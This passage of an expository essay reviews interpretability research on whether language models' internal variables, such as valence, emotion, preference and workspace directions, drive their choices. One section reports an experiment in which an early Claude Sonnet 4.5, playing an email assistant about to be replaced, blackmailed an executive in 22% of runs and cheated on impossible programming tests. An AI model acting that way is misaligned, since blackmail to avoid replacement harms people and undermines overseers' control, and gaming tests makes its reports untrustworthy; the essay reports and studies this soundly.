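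The analysis closest to a margin test correlated the digits' logits with each activation's position along the valence axis, which is the average pleasure activation minus the average pain activation. The correlation reached 0.86 at the last token and 0.99 one token earlier. But it was calculated across pain and pleasure prompts together, so it could come entirely from the difference between the two groups. A margin test requires the correlation within each group. Bianco and Shiller note that the earlier token is often the final "3" in the instruction to answer "1, 2, or 3", and suggest changing the order of the digits or replacing them with neutral symbols.

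### Steering the choice

Bianco and Shiller then steered along the valence axis at the last token, at strengths from −200 to +200. They compared this axis with the direction that separates the output vectors of "2" and "3", which should change the margin by design.

| Direction and place | Change in margin at +200 | Change in margin at −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence axis, residual stream after layer 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |
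| Valence axis, attention output at layer 14 | +2.00 | −2.19 |
| Output direction, residual stream after layer 15 | +49.81 | −59.19 |

At layer 15, the largest positive push along the valence axis raised the share of "2" from 78% to 90%, and the largest negative push lowered it to 42%. The direction can therefore affect the choice, but Bianco and Shiller report no random control, so it may have no more influence than an arbitrary direction.

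The steering result is not yet evidence of a special role for valence, because a random push of the same size would probably move the margin about as much. Near zero, the output direction changed the margin by 0.413 per unit, so the gradient of the margin must be at least that long. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has about a sixtieth of the gradient's effect. A random push of 200 would then move the margin by about 1.4, or by 0.8 to 1.0 if we instead scale down the output direction's measured effects at full strength. The valence axis moved it by 0.94 and 1.56. The estimate is rough, because such large pushes may take the activations outside their normal range.

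The effect also changed sign between layers. Pushing towards pleasure after layer 13 lowered the margin by 0.69, but doing so at the neighbouring layers raised it. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model represents valence differently at different depths. Directions with no particular connection to the choice could also raise the margin at some layers and lower it at others.

They conclude that steering works mainly at large strengths, because pushes of up to 2 had no visible effect. But nearly all the margins they report are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the model ran at low numerical precision. If the margin responded linearly to steering at layer 15, a push of 2 would change it by only about 0.01, which rounding could hide.

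### The digit problem

The prompts always paired pleasure with 2 and pain with 3, so the valence axis captures the difference between "if you select 2" and "if you select 3" as well as between pleasure and pain. Pushing along the axis might simply make the model more likely to output the digit 2.

An experiment that attached each feeling to each digit equally often would separate these explanations, because the average pleasure activation minus the average pain activation would no longer contain the difference between the digits. If the resulting direction represented how pleasant the stated feeling is, pushing towards pleasure should favour whichever digit the feeling belongs to, raising the margin when that digit is 2 and lowering it when it is 3. If the push favoured 2 in both cases, the direction would not be acting as a measure of pleasantness.

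By the same reasoning, making the feeling more pleasant in the pain prompts should make 3 more attractive and lower the margin. An average over pain and pleasure prompts could hide this in the original results, so the two effects need to be reported separately.

### Ablation, heads and missing layers

Removing the valence component after layer 15 lowered the margin from 1.25 to 1.125. Replacing the whole activation with the average for pain or pleasure left it at 1.25. Bianco and Shiller think the model may spread the information over several components, and the averages may have been poor replacements. They recommend patching between prompts that match in wording and intensity.

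Another explanation is that the last token does not yet encode the decision at this depth. The study examined only the first 16 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 blocks, and it calls layers 14 and 15 late. The 26 blocks after them can still get information about the pain directly from earlier tokens. In that case, patching the last token at layer 15 would have little effect even if the description determined the choice. Repeating the interventions at every layer, and at the tokens that describe the feeling, would show where this information affects the decision.

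At layer 14, the researchers also patched and ablated individual attention heads. The margins for pleasure and pain differed by 0.063 after patching head 2 or head 3 alone, but did not differ after patching heads 1, 2 and 3 together. Patching all 16 heads gave a difference of 0.188. Patching the combined attention output, which should have nearly the same effect, gave 0.063. Ablating head 2 raised the margin by 0.063, and ablating all the heads lowered it by the same amount.

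Bianco and Shiller take this as evidence that several heads share the effect. But a change of 0.063 is the smallest step in most of their measurements, so it could be due to rounding. They tested only heads 0 to 3 individually, and acknowledge that they used few prompts and no uncertainty intervals. Repeating the experiment with more prompts, higher numerical precision and random heads for comparison could distinguish a distributed mechanism from no mechanism at this layer.

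### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that avoid some of these problems. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and used its activations to find a direction, or vector, for each emotion.

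These vectors can classify emotional text, but that is weak evidence of anything beyond word associations. The story writer had instructions not to name the emotion, but a story about despair still uses words that often appear near "despair". Barenholtz tested this with an independent replication's stories about 12 emotions, since the original stories were unavailable. Averages of static word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

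A more informative test changes only the dose in a prompt where a user says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector becomes less active. The surrounding words cannot explain the change because they stay the same.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for positive emotions. Steering with such a vector while the model read one option made it prefer that option more. Because the steering was applied to the option's text, its effect did not depend on a fixed link between an emotion and a digit.

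In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on the rate of cheating in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass.

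General disruption would not easily explain why the two vectors had opposite effects. But the effect also depended on how strong the steering was. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

These results support the claim that the vectors influence behaviour. It is less certain that "desperate" is the right name for one of them, because stories about desperate people also involve urgency and a lack of good options. Comparing it with a vector from stories about urgent but hopeful situations would help to separate desperation from urgency. Anthropic also reports that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, whoever it belongs to. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleading emails and again when the model was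 deciding what to do, so it is not specific to the model's own emotional state.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

A probe for preference has a similar ambiguity. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict the model's choices without measuring how much the model values anything. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 research report from a project supervised by Patrick Butlin, tests for this by changing what the model prefers and checking whether the probe's output changes to match.

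The model, Gemma-3-27B, repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete. From these choices, the study gave each of 10,000 tasks a utility $\mu$ such that

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an advantage of 1 raises the chance to 84%. A ridge probe then learned to predict a task's utility from the activation at layer 31 of 62, when the model had seen only that task and not the alternative.

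On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.86. When the study left a whole topic out of training, the correlation on that topic was still 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a probe on the outputs of a separate model that encodes the meaning of text. A task's topic therefore explains only part of the result. A probe on Gemma before its instruction training reached 0.63, which is puzzling if the probe measures an assistant's preferences, since that model had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The report suggests that the earlier model may represent the values of whatever character it is writing, or may have purely descriptive features that correlate with value.

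The study then added instructions such as "You hate cheese" and measured how the choices and the probe scores changed. For tasks about the topics in the instructions, the two changes had a correlation of 0.95. The probe also worked when preferences conflicted, such as when a character who loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious was given a mathematics problem about cheese. A probe that only detected mathematics would give the same score whatever the character liked.

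The probe worked less well for some characters. Its correlation with each character's preferences was 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 for a devotee of beauty, but 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, who preferred harmful requests. A direction that measured value for any character should have worked for the sadist too. The original probe may partly detect whether a task is harmless or constructive, which usually coincides with what the assistant prefers. A probe trained on the villain's choices predicted the sadist's preferences at 0.68, so the activations contained information about those preferences that the original probe did not capture.

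The causal test used 300 pairs of tasks between which the model was undecided. It added the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At 3% of the activation's length, this shifted the probability of choosing the first task by about 17%. A random direction had an average effect of −0.8%, indistinguishable from zero. Beyond 5%, the model's text became incoherent.

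Steering along the same direction also changed the model's ratings of single tasks, but only when applied at the start of the model's turn or during its answer. Steering at the task's tokens, which had affected the model's choices between paired tasks, made no noticeable difference to the ratings. The report describes its causal evidence as weak and leaves open what else determines the model's preferences.

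### A variable that influences choice

A positive result in these experiments supports the claim that an internal variable influences the model's choice, provided that steering along the variable's direction has more effect than a matched random control. The preference study meets this standard when the model was undecided between tasks. Bianco and Shiller's results do not meet it because they lack a random control. To call the variable pain or preference, researchers also need to show that it still tracks pain or preference when the words, digits and topics change.

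Even then, the result would not decide between the two readings that Keeling and colleagues described. A model that was only imitating a person in pain would also have to use its representation of pain to choose an answer, so steering that representation would change the choice under either reading. Varying whose pain the prompt describes could help. If steering along the same direction had the same effect when the model predicted a stranger's choice, the direction would look more like general knowledge of how pain affects decisions than a motive of the model's own.

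None of these studies claims to show that models have feelings. Bianco and Shiller say learned word associations, instruction-following and social scripts could explain their results without any experience. Anthropic says its results do not show whether language models feel anything. Keeling and colleagues warn that trade-offs are weaker evidence of sentience in language models than in animals, because the argument for animals also relies on their having bodies and brains similar to ours. The preference study defines value by what the model chooses, and its author notes that this may not be the kind of value that matters for sentience.

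## How far does the comparison with brains hold?

One assumption behind the decoder's dictum is that the next stage of processing can read whatever a linear classifier can. This is only roughly true of brains but almost exactly true of transformers, because every attention head and MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the entries in the residual stream, after some rescaling. A linear probe does the same thing with weights fitted to a researcher's labels.

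Brains and language models also contain quantities that behave like evidence for a decision, such as neural firing in the monkey brain area LIP and Qwen's output margin. In both, a signal that is easy to read may matter little, as separate studies found for LIP in judgements of motion and for the starts of phrases in BERT. Both can compensate for damage, but the monkeys needed at least part of a session, while a language model's later layers adjust within a single run.

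### Differences that affect a margin test

A language model computes the same activations every time it receives the same input, apart from occasional rounding differences. One run with an intervention and one without it are therefore enough to measure the effect on that input. But this consistency also rules out a useful kind of evidence available to neuroscientists, who can show a monkey the same dots hundreds of times and check whether random changes in a neuron's firing predict the monkey's choices. Because the dots stay the same, they can't explain such a correlation. With a language model, researchers have to vary the input instead, and whatever they vary may affect the probe margin and the output separately. Sampling the model's answers at random doesn't help, because that randomness enters after the logits, so no activation can predict it.

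The lack of a reaction time within a pass creates a different problem. Reaction time and a classifier's distance come from separate measurements, whereas the output margin is itself a linear function of the final activation. Suppose a probe has weights $w$, and $d$ is the difference between the output vectors for two answers. If we ignore the final rescaling, the correlation between the two margins at the last layer is

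$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, d}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)(d^\top \Sigma\, d)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. If the activations vary equally in every direction, this is just the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $d$. At 60°, the correlation is 0.5, whatever the probe detects. A correlation in a middle layer is more informative, because the model still has to process the activation before it answers.

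An fMRI classifier may miss information that single neurons carry, as it did for faces in macaques. A researcher can record every number in a language model, so incomplete recording can't explain a failed probe there. But there are also many more places to look. A model with 32 layers has 3,200 activations for a prompt of 100 tokens, one for each layer and token. If none of them were related to the output, testing each separately at the 5% level would produce about 160 significant correlations by chance.

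Researchers can also edit a network far more precisely than a brain. A drug silences a whole area, while an ablation can remove one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This precision is the main advantage of language models, because it lets researchers directly test hypotheses drawn from margins. But even a mathematically exact edit may remove several concepts that share a direction, or produce an activation that no input would.

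### A microprocessor with no missing data

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested whether complete data is enough to understand a system. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, and engineers already knew how the chip worked.

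Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain lesions. Just under half of the removals broke all three games and a similar number broke none, but some broke only one. Each transistor contributes to simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which one game may depend on at a point when another does not. It would therefore be a mistake to call these transistors specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, as the usual reasoning would. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although these transistors have no direct role in setting it.

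Researchers can make the same mistakes with language models. The brightness result resembles a successful probe, and the Donkey Kong transistors resemble an ablation that harms only one task. A better test is to change a value and predict the new result, as researchers do with interchange interventions.

A chip may be an unusually hard case. Engineers designed it to reuse the same parts for any program, and three games are a small sample of what it can do. Brains and trained networks may divide their work in ways that these methods detect more easily. But the study shows that the methods can give misleading answers even when the data are complete and free of noise.

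### What makes an activation a representation?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding gives three criteria for a representation: it must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the representation must be able to misrepresent the property. Each criterion needs its own test.

A margin test shows that information in a model's representations varies with the model's behaviour. This is more than a probe shows, since a probe only tests whether the information is present. But it doesn't show that the model uses the information, which is what an intervention tests.

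Unlike a mere sign, a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, and people use it to find fires, but smoke from a theatre machine isn't wrong about anything. To find misrepresentation in a language model, researchers need cases where an activation has the wrong value and the model uses it. Suppose a probe classifies a false statement as true, and the model also answers True. The probe may be inaccurate, but if changing the activation's value to "false" corrects the answer, the error was probably in the model's own representation.

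Margins can help to find such cases, because a large margin on the wrong side suggests that the model encoded the wrong value clearly.

### A workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude models with the brain, using global workspace theory as a guide. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read from. A person can then report the information, reason with it and use it in an unfamiliar task. The workspace holds little at a time, so information has to compete for entry.

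Since people can usually put accessible information into words, the researchers looked for directions in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They measured how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final activation at the same token and every later token $t'$, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

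The matrix $J_\ell$ converts an activation from layer $\ell$ into the form that the model's final map takes as input. Multiplying the final map by $J_\ell$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called a J-lens vector. This vector works like a probe for its token, but its weights come from the model's gradients instead of labelled examples. Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general tendency to make the model mention spiders, for example, from its effect in one particular sentence.

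The "J-space" is the set of all points you can reach by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most. It is not a subspace, because all the J-lens vectors together can span the whole residual stream. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

### Swapping a thought

To test whether Claude uses these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two of them in an activation. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap, it completed the sentence with 6.

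This example bears on all of Harding's criteria. The J-lens decoded "spider" from the activations although the word was not in the prompt, and the swap changed the answer to one that was correct for an ant. The model therefore used a wrong value, although the researchers had put it there. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

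Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17%. If the "spider" vector worked only because it overlaps with the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, they represented each intermediate concept by a difference in means and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they kept the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space.

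They made a similar comparison by having Claude think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Here they scaled all the changes to the same length, which enlarged the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder, since it held only 6–7% of the variance. The result shows that the J-space part has more effect per unit of length, but it exaggerates the difference between the two parts' effects at their natural sizes.

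The theory also predicts that many processes can read the same information. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to match. Swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 cases across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 cases at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, where the original J-lens vector was only weakly active. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

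### Tasks that bypass the J-space

According to the theory, practised skills do not need the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

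Claude could still read the unaltered passage while continuing it, so this result alone doesn't show that continuation bypasses the J-space. A second experiment avoids the problem by making the swap at every token. Claude was given passages with line breaks at a regular width, and it could continue them with breaks in about the right place. As it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude therefore seems to track line length in one form for formatting and in another for answering questions.

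The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words that Claude was likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were hardly affected. This experiment resembles the lesion study of the microprocessor, and harder tasks may simply be easier to disrupt. The swaps are better evidence because they lead to a specific new answer.

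### From an ambiguous input to one interpretation

One experiment is close to a margin test. In the neuronal version of the theory, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden amplification of one interpretation. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using a share $\alpha$ of A. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation $h_\alpha$ lay between the activations for the pure inputs, $h_A$ and $h_B$:

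$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B) \cdot (h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

The value $s$ is 0 at B and 1 at A. A probe with weights $h_A - h_B$ and its boundary halfway between $h_A$ and $h_B$ would have a margin of $(s - 0.5)\,\|h_A - h_B\|$.

In early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. A margin test on early layers would therefore measure the strength of the evidence, while a test on later layers would mostly measure which interpretation had prevailed.

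Sharp switching does not require competition for a workspace. If each layer changes $s$ to $3s^2 - 2s^3$, five layers turn 0.6 into 0.97 and 0.4 into 0.03, although each layer makes only a modest change. The sharp switch appeared near the layer where other measurements place the start of the workspace and stayed about as sharp afterwards, which is stronger evidence for a workspace than sharpness alone.

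The comparison is also limited by a difference in noise. In people, the same stimulus at the threshold of awareness can produce ignition on one trial and not on the next. Claude gives the same result for the same mixture every time, so the researchers could find a split between ignition and no ignition only by comparing different sentences.

### What the commentators made of it

Anthropic invited three responses, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. The table lists the main parallels and differences that they and the researchers discuss.

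| | Human workspace, according to the theory | J-space in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Report | People can report its contents | Swapping J-lens vectors changes what Claude reports |
| Capacity | Very small; working memory typically holds 3 or 4 items | About 25 active vectors, but probably only one or two separate ideas per layer |
| Sharing | Long-range connections carry information across the brain | Later layers amplify J-lens vectors, and some attention heads copy them to later tokens |
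| Entry | Ignition, with competition between contents | Ambiguous inputs settle on one interpretation, with only limited evidence of competition |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | The same units also carry other information |
| Duration | Recurrent loops sustain a thought | Information passes once through the layers, then continues through written tokens |
| Past information | Working memory fades within seconds | Attention can retrieve activations from any earlier token |

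Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories from a conversation, so any representation it has of itself is likely to be very different from a person's. They proposed further tests from human research, and Anthropic ran some of them. In one, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for France in early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when that was the task, but made Claude about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country. Early J-space activity therefore seems to help Claude suppress an obvious answer, as the prefrontal cortex does in people.

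Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form a single system. Some might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly interact. The wide influence of J-lens vectors does not settle this, because the method selects directions that affect the output. The study also does not show that the rest of Claude consists of specialised modules for the workspace to connect, as the original theory requires.

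Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and the multilingual tests worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the overlap between "France" and "Paris" could still explain these results.

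### Does a shared function show a shared process?

Dehaene and Naccache find the likeness informative because nobody designed Claude to have a workspace. If training produced one anyway, a workspace may be a general solution for using the same information flexibly in many tasks. In their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered such a workspace, so they see Claude as having many of the ingredients of consciousness. The theory also led researchers to experiments they might not otherwise have tried, including the ones on automatic tasks.

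The argument against the comparison is that very different processes can follow the same mathematics. A blood test with a noisy reading and a fixed cut-off would show all four signatures that Kumaran and colleagues found in Qwen's output margin. For example, readings far from the cut-off would be right more often, and when the test got a clear case wrong, the reading would usually be close to the cut-off. These signatures would show that the test compares a noisy quantity with a cut-off, but not that it decides as a person does.

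Nanda similarly explains most of the workspace findings without reference to the brain. A model that answers a two-step question has to store the intermediate result somewhere. If many later components use that result, it is efficient to store it in a consistent direction that all of them can read. This explanation predicts the spider and France results just as well as global workspace theory does. Favouring the theory would require results that a simple working memory would not predict, such as strong competition between unrelated thoughts. The evidence for such competition is still modest. Claude can represent two concepts at once, but it has difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while also thinking about something else.

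Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long add that theories of consciousness mostly explain why some human brain states are conscious and others are not. These theories can leave out conditions that every human brain meets, such as having living cells or a body to regulate, even if consciousness depends on them. The authors therefore treat the findings as evidence that some information in Claude is accessible, but remain highly uncertain about whether Claude has experiences.

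Margin tests do not depend on settling this dispute. Their prediction, which comes from neuroscience, can be useful even if brains and language models make decisions differently.
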